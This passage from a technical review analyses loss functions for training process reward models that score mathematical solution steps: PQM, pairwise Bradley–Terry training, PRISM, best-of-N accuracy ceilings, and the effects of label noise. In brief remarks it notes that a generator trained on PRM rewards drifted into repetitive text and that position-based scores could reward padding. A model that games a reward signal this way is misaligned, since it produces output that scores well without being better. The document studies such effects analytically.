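which is the weight of a single incorrect step with a margin of $\zeta+\log k$. With eight incorrect steps, the effective margin is 2.1 higher. Keeping the pseudo-negatives therefore strengthens the margin by an amount that depends on how much text happens to follow the error, which is not a very sensible reason to change it. Raising $\zeta$ and keeping only the first error does the same job more evenly.

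### Whether real generators follow the order

To check the assumption, Li and Li used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy. They took 128 correct and 128 incorrect solutions of more than six steps from a public dataset and sampled 32 continuations from each prefix. A smaller mathematics model labelled the next steps by running its own rollouts. Correct next steps and correct answers were both more common after correct prefixes. The estimated success probability rose along the correct steps, where it was generally above 0.5, and mostly fell along the incorrect steps, where it was generally below 0.15.

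This supports the large gap between correct and incorrect steps. It is weaker evidence for the gradual rise and fall, because Li and Li counted every prefix in a rejected solution as incorrect, and sorting solutions by how they turn out produces such a pattern almost automatically. Suppose a model has a success probability of 0.5, and its next step moves this to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance. Among the solutions that go on to succeed, those at 0.7 are more common, so the average after the step is 0.58. Among the failures it is 0.42. Nothing in this calculation refers to whether the step was correct. In general, if the solutions come from the model that runs the rollouts, the average among successful solutions is

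$$\mathbb{E}[p_t\mid\text{success}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_t^2]}{p_0}$$

and this can never fall as $t$ grows. The solutions in the check came from a dataset and not from Llama, so the formula applies only approximately. A more informative test would measure how often an individual correct step lowers the success probability.

Some correct steps certainly do. Suppose a generator is about to solve a quadratic equation. It factors the equation 60% of the time and then succeeds in 90% of cases. It starts on the quadratic formula 30% of the time, which is equally valid, but makes slips in the arithmetic and succeeds in only half. In the remaining 10% it makes an error that it never repairs. Its success probability before the step is

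$$0.6\times0.9+0.3\times0.5=0.69$$

Factoring raises this to 0.9 and starting on the formula lowers it to 0.5, although both steps are correct.

The proof above does not account for this because it uses a single number, $S_+$, for every correct prefix at step $m$. It holds for the average correct step, which here leads to success 77% of the time. The loss applies the order to each individual step, so it would train the PRM to score the formula step above the step before it.

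An ideal policy would do the arithmetic without slips and succeed by either route, so its success probability would be close to 1 after every correct step, leaving little to rank. Small differences near 1 can still be large in logits (0.99 and 0.999 are 2.3 logits apart), but measuring them would take thousands of rollouts, and PQM's training data contain no such measurements. PQM orders correct steps entirely by their position in the solution.

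A PRM could therefore eliminate much of this part of the loss by counting steps. Under the last-step rule, that would favour long solutions. Li and Li use the minimum, which favours them less.

PQM's tendency to score later steps higher could reward padding in reinforcement learning. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues used PQM's step scores as rewards, the generator reached 72.0% on MATH500 but drifted into repetitive text, as it did with the ordinary cross-entropy PRM, so this tendency can't be the only cause. Li and Li's theory suggests a safer reward, the change $Q_t-Q_{t-1}$, whose sum depends only on the first and last scores. They derive it by treating $Q_{t-1}$ as the average of $Q_t$ over possible next steps. This holds for success probabilities but not for their logits, so it would be better to calculate the reward from $\sigma(Q_t)$.

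### Cross-entropy as a special case

Li and Li claim that classification is a special case of their framework. This claim concerns the two methods' targets and relies on the extreme case in which success probabilities equal the hard labels.

In that case, however, all correct steps tie and all incorrect steps tie, so the gradual order that PQM adds is lost. The result also doesn't show that PQM is a more general way to estimate success, because cross-entropy on soft labels targets the success probability of whichever model ran the rollouts without assuming that errors persist.

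There is a more exact connection between the two losses. Take a solution with one step and set $\zeta=0$. If the step is correct, the anchor's term is zero and the step's own term is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_1}}{1+e^{z_1}}=-\log\sigma(z_1)$$

If the step is incorrect, only the anchor's term remains, which equals $-\log(1-\sigma(z_1))$. The losses for a correct and an incorrect step are thus the two terms of binary cross-entropy. PQM can therefore be read as cross-entropy in which the steps of a solution share denominators, plus a margin. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, similarly proves that a Plackett–Luce ranking of one item above an anchor with score 0 reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

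### Comparing scores across solutions

Best-of-N compares different solutions, but PQM ranks steps only within a single solution. This would be a serious problem for most ranking losses. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) shows that common losses for ranking documents are translation-invariant, so adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. *Explain then Rank* (2024) points out that the scores therefore have no fixed scale. If PQM ranked only the steps, a PRM could add 10 to every logit in one solution and subtract 10 from every logit in another without changing the loss, and best-of-N would be meaningless.

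The anchor prevents this because the PRM can't change the anchor's score, so shifting all the other scores changes the loss. Lowering all six logits in the running example by 5 leaves every comparison between steps unchanged, but it raises the loss at $\zeta=0$ from 0.77 to 4.03 because the correct steps are now below the anchor. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) describes a similar method for recommendation systems, CalSoftmax, which adds virtual candidates to a ranking loss to obtain calibrated outputs.

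Setting the anchor to zero is still a simplification, because it assumes a 50% chance of success on every problem. In the theory, $Q_0$ is the Q-value of the problem before any steps, so it should be higher for easier problems. The simplification does little harm in best-of-N or beam search, where all candidates answer the same problem and share the same true $Q_0$. It matters when a user compares scores across problems, for example to decide which answers to send to a human checker. Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested such comparisons by pooling solutions to different problems and measuring how well each PRM ranked the right ones above the wrong ones. Conditional reward modelling did better than PQM and the other baselines.

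Even on one problem, the anchor only loosely constrains the scores. The order among correct steps is the same in every training solution, so a PRM that recognises those steps can keep reducing the loss by spreading their scores further apart. The loss contains no information about how far apart the true Q-values are. PQM's outputs are expected to have the same order as the Q-values, but $\sigma(z_t)$ is not an estimate of a success probability, even though Li and Li present it as one in their examples.

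Their main case study is the solution to $x=\sqrt{11-2x}+4$ with a sign error in step 4, on which the cross-entropy PRM's scores declined slowly. PQM gave the seven steps these logits:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (error) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −0.31 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −5.45 | −5.49 | −6.16 | −6.81 |
| $\sigma(z_t)$ | 0.424 | 0.487 | 0.482 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

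Anyone looking at the row would find the error from the fall at step 4, but a threshold of 0.5 fails to locate it because it rejects step 1, which is correct. All three correct steps are below the anchor, although under the theory none should be.

The margin probably accounts for part of this, since it lowers the score of any step the PRM is unsure about. Imagine one-step solutions that look identical to the PRM, and let a share $m$ of them be correct. Adding up their losses with equal weight, the best-fitting logit satisfies

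$$m\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)=(1-m)\,\sigma(z+\zeta)$$

For $m=0.5$ the solution is $z=-\zeta/2$. With $\zeta=4$, a step with a 50% chance of being correct gets a score of 0.12, and one with a 60% chance gets 0.35. The score doesn't come close to the actual probability until 90%, where it is 0.89. Anyone using PQM to locate errors should therefore choose the threshold on labelled solutions.

A single threshold may not separate correct steps from wrong ones. Li and Li show four more solutions to the same equation, only one of them correct. In the correct solution, the logits rise from −0.25 to 0.16 over the first five steps and then drop to −1.41 at the last, which correctly discards the false root $x=1$. In another solution, the first error, a badly expanded quadratic at step 3, has a logit of −1.28. Any threshold that accepts the correct final step also accepts this error. Ranking the solutions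 by their lowest logit still picks the correct one, since the lowest logits in the three wrong ones are −3.64, −6.38 and −6.50.

Li and Li also found that PQM and the cross-entropy PRM ranked the steps of a test solution in the same order in 29% of cases. Since PQM trains the scores of correct steps to rise with position and cross-entropy does not, many of the disagreements may concern only the order among correct steps, which is irrelevant to locating the first error.

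## Comparing alternative next steps from the same prefix

PQM ranks successive steps of a single solution, but a search program usually has to choose between several candidates for the same next step. In the pens and notebooks example, the generator has written 5n + 42 − 3n = 54 and could continue with "So 2n = 54 − 42 = 12" or with "So 2n = 54 + 42 = 96". Pairwise training uses two such continuations from the same prefix and trains the PRM to score the correct one higher. Luo and colleagues tried this alongside hard and soft labels.

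### The Bradley–Terry loss

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two-item case of Plackett–Luce, the correct step wins with probability $\sigma(z^+-z^-)$, where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the correct and incorrect steps. In *Reward Modeling*, Lambert uses maximum likelihood to derive the loss $-\log\sigma(z^+-z^-)$. Its gradient is $-\sigma(z^--z^+)$ with respect to $z^+$ and $\sigma(z^--z^+)$ with respect to $z^-$, so training pushes the two logits apart with gradients of equal size.

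Suppose the partly trained PRM assigns a logit of 1 to the correct continuation and −2 to the incorrect one. The gap is 3, the loss is 0.049, and the gradient with respect to each logit has magnitude 0.047. If the logits were swapped, the loss would be 3.05 and the gradient magnitude 0.95.

Now add a quantity $c(h)$ to both logits, where $h$ is the shared prefix:

$$\big[z^++c(h)\big]-\big[z^-+c(h)\big]=z^+-z^-$$

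Adding $c$ to both steps' logits doesn't change the pairwise loss, and $c$ can be any function of the prefix, so it can differ for every problem and position. If the logits rise by 5, from 1 and −2 to 6 and 3, the pairwise loss is still 0.049, although the PRM now gives the incorrect step a score of 0.95. Cross-entropy on the same two steps would rise from 0.44 to 3.05.

The loss therefore sets no threshold for "correct" and no common level for scores across problems, or even across positions in one solution. As a result, the loss alone does not justify the minimum rule or the search for a first error. Beam search that keeps a single prefix is unaffected because all its candidates continue that prefix, but a search that keeps three prefixes compares candidates with different values of $c(h)$.

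### What supplies the level

In practice, the scores don't vary arbitrarily between prefixes, because the same network weights score every prefix and an arithmetic slip tends to look much the same wherever it occurs. This is only a tendency of networks, though, and developers usually have something more reliable to depend on.

One option is to start from a PRM already trained with cross-entropy. The pairwise loss has equal and opposite gradients with respect to the two logits, so their average would stay at its initial value if each logit could move independently. Because the logits depend on shared weights, the average can drift somewhat, and the pairwise loss doesn't correct this.

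Bounded scores also help. *rStar-Math* (2025), which trains small models on solutions found by tree search, passes the PRM's output through a tanh function to keep scores between −1 and 1. The gap between two scores can approach its maximum of 2 only if one is near 1 and the other near −1, so training to widen the gap pushes correct steps towards 1 and incorrect ones towards −1 after any prefix.

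A developer can also include pairs that don't share a prefix. At the final answer, *rStar-Math* compares the two best correct solutions with the two worst incorrect ones, each taken as a whole. *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares two solutions at every step from the point where they diverge to the end. After that point, the paired texts share only the problem and the position, so the loss puts different solutions to one problem on a common scale. It still doesn't set the level of the scores across problems. To set that level, a developer needs labelled steps, either to choose a threshold or to add a small cross-entropy term to the loss.

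### Results from tree search

*rStar-Math* provides the fairest comparison between pairwise and pointwise losses. Its tree search estimates how often each candidate step leads to a right answer. At each position, it pairs each of the two best steps that lead to right answers with each of the two worst that lead to wrong ones, giving four pairs. It also trains a second PRM on the same estimates with squared error. When the two PRMs guided the same search, the pairwise one scored higher on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The margin was 1.2 points on MATH and 2.4 on Olympiad Bench. The largest margin was on AIME 2024, where 3.3 points is one problem out of 30.

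*rStar-Math* attributes the gain from pairwise training to the imprecision of the estimates, because squared error trains the model to match each estimate exactly, while pairwise training uses only the highest and lowest. However, choosing the extremes also filters the data, and a developer could apply the same filter with a pointwise loss.

He and colleagues keep a pair only if the two steps' success rates differ by at least 0.375. When their PRM picked one of 64 Mistral-7B solutions to each GSM8K problem, 82.8% of its picks were correct, against 74.9% for the cross-entropy PRM from *Math-Shepherd*. With a stronger generator, Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the MetaMATH data, the lead shrank to 0.6 percentage points. The two PRMs had different training data, so the loss may account for only part of either gap.

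The missing level may explain a mixed result in *MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025), which scores messages in a system of several cooperating language models and trains only on pairs with the same prefix. In tree search, its 1.5-billion-parameter PRM beat an outcome model of the same size by 2 to 3 points on four benchmarks. When the PRM was used to weight votes among five finished answers, it tied with the outcome model on one benchmark and trailed by up to 1.2 points on the others. Yazdani and colleagues attribute this to the outcome model being trained for exactly that task, which is at least as plausible as the missing level. At 7 billion parameters, their PRM was ahead in the vote as well, so the larger network apparently learned a usable level even though the loss did not train for one.

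### Class imbalance and PRISM

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, from June 2026, gives a separate argument for training on pairs. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are, because one incorrect step makes the whole solution incorrect. *The Hidden Bias* argues that cross-entropy on such imbalanced data trains PRMs to accept plausible but incorrect steps. Its main example is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which accepts 69.3% of the incorrect steps in PRMBench. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect step, so training on pairs removes the imbalance.

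The imbalance is real, but its effect on a well-fitted classifier is simple. By Bayes' rule, it adds the log of the class ratio to every logit:

$$\log\frac{0.731}{0.269}=1.0$$

Adding 1.0 to every logit does not change how steps are ranked. A developer can undo the shift by giving incorrect steps 2.7 times the weight, or by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.73. Class imbalance is therefore mainly a reason to correct the overall level of the logits, and a loss that does not determine that level is an odd choice for correcting it. Imbalance is a better argument for such a loss when the network has seen too few incorrect steps to recognise them. Even then, the argument fits the main example poorly, because the Qwen team trained that PRM on the team's own filtered labels, not on PRM800K.

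The proposed method, PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling), starts from the Qwen PRM and pairs steps that PRM800K's annotators labelled after the same prefix, which gives about 26,000 pairs. It creates more pairs by treating a later step from the same solution as an incorrect next step, on the grounds that it would come too early. This "temporal lookahead" brings the total to about 220,000 pairs.

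A curriculum then orders the pairs by the gap between the PRM's two scores, starting with gaps of 0.5–1 and moving on to 0.3–0.5, 0.2–0.3 and 0.1–0.2. PRISM discards pairs that the PRM ranks incorrectly, because they are too hard to learn from reliably, and the listed stages also leave out gaps below 0.1. About 12,000 of the original pairs and 132,000 of the enlarged set remain. The scores probably came from the starting PRM. If so, training could widen the gaps in pairs that the PRM already ordered correctly, but it included no pairs in which the PRM had scored the incorrect step higher.

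PRISM's printed loss also compares scores between 0 and 1 rather than logits, so each logit's gradient is again multiplied by $r(1-r)$, the factor that weakens squared error. For a correct step scored 0.95 and an incorrect one scored 0.60, the factors are 0.048 and 0.24, so an update lowers the incorrect step's logit five times as much as it raises the correct one's. Many such pairs would lower the average score and make the PRM stricter about all steps. An incorrect step scored 0.99, the sort of mistake PRISM is meant to fix, has a factor of only 0.01.

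### PRMBench results and the decision threshold

The table gives the PRMBench results. PRMScore averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. The last column is calculated from the two error rates, as explained below.

| Further training of the Qwen PRM | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | PRMScore | Separation $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 | 1.21 |
| Pairwise, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 | 1.19 |
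| Pairwise, 12,000 pairs, curriculum | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 | 1.19 |
| Pointwise, enlarged data (132,000) | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 | 1.11 |
| PRISM (pairwise, 132,000 pairs, curriculum) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 | 1.21 |

PRISM accepts far fewer incorrect steps but rejects three times as many correct ones. Raising any classifier's threshold shifts errors in the same way, so a higher threshold might have produced some or all of this change without training.

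A standard calculation from signal detection gives a rough answer. Assume that the scores of correct and incorrect steps, on some suitable scale, follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FNR})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. Moving the threshold changes both error rates but leaves $d'$ alone. For the Qwen PRM and for PRISM, $d'$ is the same to two decimals. Under this model, raising the Qwen PRM's threshold until it accepted 47.1% of incorrect steps would make it reject 12.6% of correct ones. PRISM rejects 12.7%. A moved threshold could therefore account for the entire change, including the 2.5-point gain in PRMScore.

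The normal model may be wrong. *The Hidden Bias* plots both error rates over a range of thresholds and reports a better trade-off for PRISM, which is more direct evidence than a calculation from one point per model. The paper doesn't give numbers for the curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The most useful missing number is the Qwen PRM's false-negative rate at PRISM's false-positive rate.

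The control with a pointwise loss and PRISM are both labeled 132,000, so they appear to use the same amount of data. The control lists no curriculum, but the curriculum made little difference with 12,000 pairs. The control accepts 67.0% of incorrect steps and PRISM accepts 47.1%, but this gap overstates the benefit of ranking because the control also rejects only half as many correct steps. At the control's false-negative rate of 6.0%, a classifier with $d'=1.21$ would accept about 63% of incorrect steps. By this estimate, pairwise training lowers the false-positive rate by about 4 points compared with pointwise training, mainly because pointwise training made the PRM slightly worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect steps. A second comparison, on identical steps, gave false-positive rates of 67.3% for the pointwise loss and 61.8% for the pairwise one, but it is inconclusive without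 the false-negative rates.

*The Hidden Bias* also gives a proof that pairwise training lowers the false-positive rate at any fixed acceptance rate for correct steps. The proof assumes that pairwise training raises the scores of all correct steps by some amount and lowers the scores of all incorrect steps by the same amount. The result follows immediately from this assumption, but the PRMBench figures contradict it. If the scores of correct steps had risen, PRISM would reject fewer correct steps than the pointwise control at the same threshold, but it rejects twice as many.

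PRISM did not improve F1 overall on ProcessBench. F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K, but fell from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH and from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. It also fell from 66.1 to 64.8 on Omni-MATH, after correcting what looks like a swap of two columns in the published table. As before, PRISM located more first errors on MATH (72.6%, up from 67.0%) but recognised fewer error-free solutions (82.0%, down from 91.1%).

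### Correct steps that come too early

Nearly nine tenths of the 220,000 pairs come from temporal lookahead, so it matters whether a step that comes too early should count as incorrect. For example, after a prefix ending in 5n + 3(14 − n) = 54, the usual next step expands the bracket. A lookahead negative might be "So 2n = 54 − 42 = 12", which skips the expansion but follows easily from the equation. A human annotator would probably accept this step, and rollouts from it would nearly always succeed. Labeling it incorrect conflicts with both meanings of a step label, correctness and success probability.

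Other early steps are real faults. "Dividing by 2, n = 6", placed right after the same prefix, refers to an equation that the prefix doesn't contain. This is a useful negative for a PRM that checks whether each step follows from the written text. Temporal lookahead produces both kinds of early step and doesn't distinguish them.

A pairwise loss handles the mixture better than a pointwise one. It requires only that the expansion score higher than the shortcut, which can be defended as a preference for shown working. The pointwise control is instead trained to classify the shortcut as wrong. This may partly explain why the enlarged data helped the control so little, and it makes the control a less neutral test of the two losses. Even in a pairwise PRM, the preference undesirably favours generators that write many small steps.

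PRMBench's breakdown by type of error doesn't show much benefit from lookahead itself. PRISM's largest gain was on redundant steps and circular reasoning, where the average score rose from 52.1 to 59.7. But the 12,000 pairs without lookahead had already raised it to 57.8. The average for soundness, which includes ordinary factual and logical errors, was 71.0 before and after.

### The ceiling on best-of-N

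*The Hidden Bias* concentrates on false positives because of a theorem about best-of-N. As in the earlier calculation, a judge accepts or rejects whole solutions. It accepts every right one, which make up a share $p$ of the samples, and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. The chance that the judge accepts any one sample is

$$q=p+(1-p)\alpha$$

At least one of N samples is accepted with probability $1-(1-q)^N$, and an accepted solution is right with probability $p/q$. If the judge rejects all N, every one is wrong. Best-of-N accuracy is therefore

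$$\big[1-(1-q)^N\big]\,\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

and as N grows it approaches the ceiling $p/(p+(1-p)\alpha)$.

With $p=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.2$, $q$ is 0.44. Four samples give an accuracy of 61.5% and sixteen give 68.2%, after which more samples don't help. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises the maximum accuracy to 81.1%. With $\alpha=0$, sixteen samples give 92.6% even if the judge rejects half of the correct solutions.

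Unless $\alpha$ is exactly zero, rejecting correct solutions lowers the ceiling, by the earlier formula for accepted solutions. In the example with $\alpha=0.2$, rejecting 30% of the correct solutions lowers it from 68.2% to 60%. *The Hidden Bias*, however, concludes that false negatives only slow the approach to the ceiling. A PRM that cuts false positives by rejecting more solutions, both correct and incorrect, therefore gains less than the theorem suggests.

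PRMBench's 69.3% and 47.1% are measured on individual steps, so they can't be used as $\alpha$, which is defined for whole solutions. Suppose a solution has ten steps, one of them wrong, and the judge accepts it only if the PRM accepts every step. If the PRM's mistakes were independent, the Qwen PRM would accept the solution 47% of the time and PRISM 14% of the time. PRISM's figure is so low largely because it often rejects at least one of the nine correct steps, so it would also reject most fully correct solutions.

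Ordinary best-of-N doesn't use a yes-or-no judge either, and with many samples the highest score is far above 0.5. The ceiling then depends on how many wrong solutions get the highest scores, which is hard to infer from the false-positive rate at 0.5.

### Search and reinforcement learning

PRISM did better than the Qwen PRM in every search test, covering MATH500, AIME 2024 and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. *The Hidden Bias* reports gains of up to 22% in guided beam search and up to 33% in best-of-N, but doesn't state whether these are percentage points. It presents the results as plots. The MATH500 tests used only 100 problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The gains were larger for solutions by a Llama model than for those by Qwen models.

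*The Hidden Bias* uses "best-of-N" to mean a weighted vote, in which each answer receives the sum of the scores of the solutions that reach it. Shifting all the scores up or down can improve the result of this vote even if the solutions keep the same ranking. Suppose two solutions with the same wrong answer score 0.80 each and one with the right answer scores 0.95. The wrong answer wins by 1.60 to 0.95. If all three logits are lowered by 3, the scores become 0.17, 0.17 and 0.49, so the right answer wins. Some of PRISM's gain in these votes may come from stricter scores in general, and adjusting the Qwen PRM's logits would be an easy way to test this.

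For reinforcement learning, the argument for pairs rests on a known formula. When training rewards high scores but penalises distance from the original generator, with strength $\lambda$, the best policy for a single step satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(s^+)}{\pi^*(s^-)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^-)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r^+-r^-}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the two candidate steps $s^+$ and $s^-$. Only the difference between the scores appears, so a shift $c(h)$ does no harm. Over a whole solution it can, because the generator's earlier steps determine which prefixes it reaches later. If one way of setting up a problem happens to lead to prefixes with a high $c(h)$, training will favour that set-up whether or not it is any better.

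*The Hidden Bias* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator with each PRM as the source of rewards:

| Benchmark | Rewards from the Qwen PRM | Rewards from PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| MATH500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Olympiad | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The gain on GSM8K is too large to be explained by chance in which problems were chosen. But the AMC scores correspond to 3 and 8 correct answers out of 83, and the MATH500 scores differ by 8 problems out of 500. Scores on AIME, Minerva and Olympiad did not improve. The comparison includes neither the generator before training nor one trained on final answers alone, so PRISM may have only harmed the generator less than the Qwen PRM did.

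## How label noise affects each loss

The usual argument for a ranking loss is that rollout labels are noisy, but two steps can still be in the right order when both labels are inaccurate. Xie and colleagues describe classifying each step with cross-entropy as sensitive to noisy labels. Whether a ranking loss handles noise better depends on the kind of label error.

### The errors in rollout labels

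Rollout labels contain the errors described earlier: wrong steps labelled 1 because a rollout corrected them, correct steps labelled 0 because every rollout failed later, pseudo-negatives, and sampling error.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured where these errors fall. They ran eight rollouts from every step of the ProcessBench solutions, with four models, and compared the first step labelled 0 with the first error the experts marked. They also estimated how often each model solved each problem from scratch, which they call the model's self-confidence.

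Labels that put the error too early were mostly on problems with low self-confidence, where the model often fails even from a correct prefix. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, labels that put the error too late were mostly on problems with high self-confidence, because the model could repair wrong steps. For a Llama model, these late labels were spread more evenly. When a label misplaced the error on a high-confidence problem, it usually put the error too late, and small misses were more common than large ones.

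So the errors are far from random. Their rate depends on the problem, and false-positive labels tend to sit just before the first 0.

### What a comparison cancels

Suppose rollouts on an easy problem succeed 90% of the time from a correct next step and 40% from an incorrect one, while on a hard problem the rates are 30% and 2%. Soft-label cross-entropy trains the PRM to score the incorrect step on the easy problem (0.4) above the correct step on the hard one (0.3). A pairwise loss compares only steps with the same prefix, so it trains the PRM to score the correct step above the incorrect one on each problem.

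*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* splits each pair of scores into their average and the gap between them. A hard problem or a weak completing model lowers both success probabilities. Much of this effect is on the average, which does not affect the pairwise loss.

This has limited benefit because best-of-N compares only solutions to the same problem, and a pairwise loss alone doesn't set a threshold that can be used across problems.

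PQM benefits even less because it starts from hard labels. If a rollout from a correct step succeeds 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, and the step is labeled incorrect. PQM then ranks the step below the start of the problem, and no later comparison corrects this.

Pairs built from hard labels don't remove noise by themselves either. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the chances that two candidate steps get the label 1, errors included, and keep the pair only if the labels differ. If the two labels are independent, the first step wins with probability

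$$\frac{r_1(1-r_2)}{r_1(1-r_2)+r_2(1-r_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}-\log\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}\right)$$

The gap that minimizes the pairwise loss therefore equals the difference between the two logits that cross-entropy would fit, so label noise changes the gap and this difference by the same amount.

The result changes when both labels share a source of error that the PRM can't detect. Suppose half the problems are easy for the completing model and half are hard, but the PRM can't distinguish them. On the easy problems, a correct step gets the label 1 with probability 0.989 and an incorrect step with probability 0.818. On the hard ones, the probabilities are 0.182 and 0.011. Cross-entropy fits the averages, 0.586 for correct steps and 0.414 for incorrect ones, which are only 0.7 logits apart. The pairwise loss fits a gap of 3 logits, because that is the gap within each kind of problem.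 Both losses order the steps correctly, but the wider gap should be easier to learn from limited data. The size of this benefit depends on how poorly the PRM predicts difficulty from the text of the problem.

### Order under sampling error

If two steps have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 and each gets eight rollouts, at least one of the two estimates is off by more than 0.1 in 68% of cases, but the counts of successful rollouts are in the wrong order in only 2%. The table also shows the effect of keeping only pairs whose counts differ by at least three, which is equivalent to the minimum gap of 0.375 that He et al. required.

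| Success probabilities | Right order | Tie | Reversed | Right by 3 or more | Reversed by 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 66% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 56% | 18% | 25% | 20% | 5% |

The order of two steps that are far apart is much more reliable than their estimates, and requiring a minimum gap removes almost all the remaining reversals. But when the steps are close together, one in five of the pairs that meet this requirement is still reversed.

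The comparison has to use the counts, though, because hard labels give both steps in the first row a 1 in 98% of cases, which leaves no order to learn. Sampling error also does limited harm to soft-label cross-entropy, because the errors average out over similar prefixes.

With a pointwise loss, a developer who doubts a label can only reduce its weight, change it or drop it. A ranking loss also lets the developer leave out a doubtful comparison without discarding the step. PQM does this by ignoring the order among incorrect steps, many of which are pseudo-negatives. *BioPRM* (2026), which trains a PRM to check biological protocols, adds a pairwise loss with a weight of 0.1 to its classification loss. Each of its 10,586 pairs matches a correct protocol with a version that differs in one field of one step. Another 788 incorrect protocols had no exact match, so *BioPRM* leaves them out of the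 ranking but still allows them in the classification data.

### Random flips and the order of scores

Now suppose that a step is correct with probability $p$ and that chance flips its label with probability $\eta$. The label is 1 if the step is correct and the label survives, or if the step is incorrect and the label flips:

$$(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p$$

This is the new optimum for both cross-entropy and squared error. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, it rises with $p$, so the steps keep their order. It also equals 0.5 exactly when $p$ does, so an ideally trained PRM with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the same steps as before. With $\eta=0.2$, a step with $p=0.9$ gets a score of 0.74 and one with $p=0.1$ gets 0.26.

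Best-of-N under the minimum or last-step rule is therefore unaffected, but the product rule is affected. Ten steps with $p=0.99$ each have a product of 0.90, and two steps with $p=0.7$ each have a product of 0.49. When 20% of labels are flipped, the products become 0.10 and 0.38, so the product rule selects the worse solution because it has fewer steps.

Real labels have unequal error rates. If a share $a$ of incorrect steps get a 1 and a share $b$ of correct steps get a 0, the optimum is

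$$a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

If $a+b<1$, the scores still rank steps in the same order, but the threshold moves. With $a=0.4$ and $b=0.05$, the score reaches 0.5 at $p=0.18$, so a PRM with a threshold of 0.5 accepts steps that are probably wrong. A developer can fix this by using a few hundred human labels to choose a higher threshold.

Label noise does more harm when $a$ and $b$ vary between problems, as they do in the measurements by Ding and colleagues. Suppose $a=0.7$ and $b=0$ on an easy problem, and $a=0.02$ and $b=0.4$ on a hard one. A step on the easy problem with a 10% chance of being correct gets a score of 0.73, while a step on the hard problem with a 90% chance gets 0.54. Any single threshold that accepts the hard-problem step also accepts the easy-problem step, which is much less likely to be correct. The scores still rank steps correctly within each problem.

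Squared error has the same optimum as cross-entropy, but its gradient is much smaller when the PRM's score strongly contradicts the label. If the PRM scores a wrong step 0.01 and the label is falsely 1, the gradient with respect to the logit is −0.99 with cross-entropy and −0.02 with squared error. The factor $r(1-r)$, which hinders squared error from correcting confident mistakes, also limits the effect of these false labels.

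There is little sign that squared error's protective factor helps in practice. Li and Li trained PRMs on the rollout labels of *Math-Shepherd* with squared error and with cross-entropy. In best-of-N on MATH500, averaged over three generators and five values of N, squared error on the hard labels reached 36.1%, below the 38.0% for cross-entropy. The protective factor exists only if the output passes through a sigmoid, so the comparison is a fair test only if their squared-error model had one.

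### A false-positive label under PQM

The flip formula describes the average effect of label noise. A single false-positive label can do more harm under PQM than under cross-entropy, because PQM gives the highest rank to the last step labelled correct.

In the running example, the rollout labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. PQM now requires step 4, which contains the mistake, to score above steps 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the gradients at the same logits as before, without dividing by the number of steps, so that the losses are comparable.

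| Step | Logit | Cross-entropy | PQM, ζ = 0 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.378 | 0.231 | −0.429 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.269 | 0.040 | −0.394 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.182 | −0.105 | −0.416 |
| 4 (false positive) | −2 | −0.881 | −0.987 | −0.991 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.082 | 1.364 |
| 6 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.082 | 1.364 |

The first push on step 4's score is only slightly stronger with PQM. But without a margin, PQM also lowers the scores of steps 1 and 2, which are both correct, so that other steps can score above them.

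The losses differ more later in training. Suppose the logit of step 4 has risen to 2, which gives a score of 0.88, while the other logits have not changed. The cross-entropy gradient on step 4 shrinks as its score approaches 1, and is now −0.12. The PQM gradient stays large until the logit is well above those of the other steps in the solution. It is still −0.57 without a margin and −0.67 with a margin of 4, even though step 4 already scores above every correct step.

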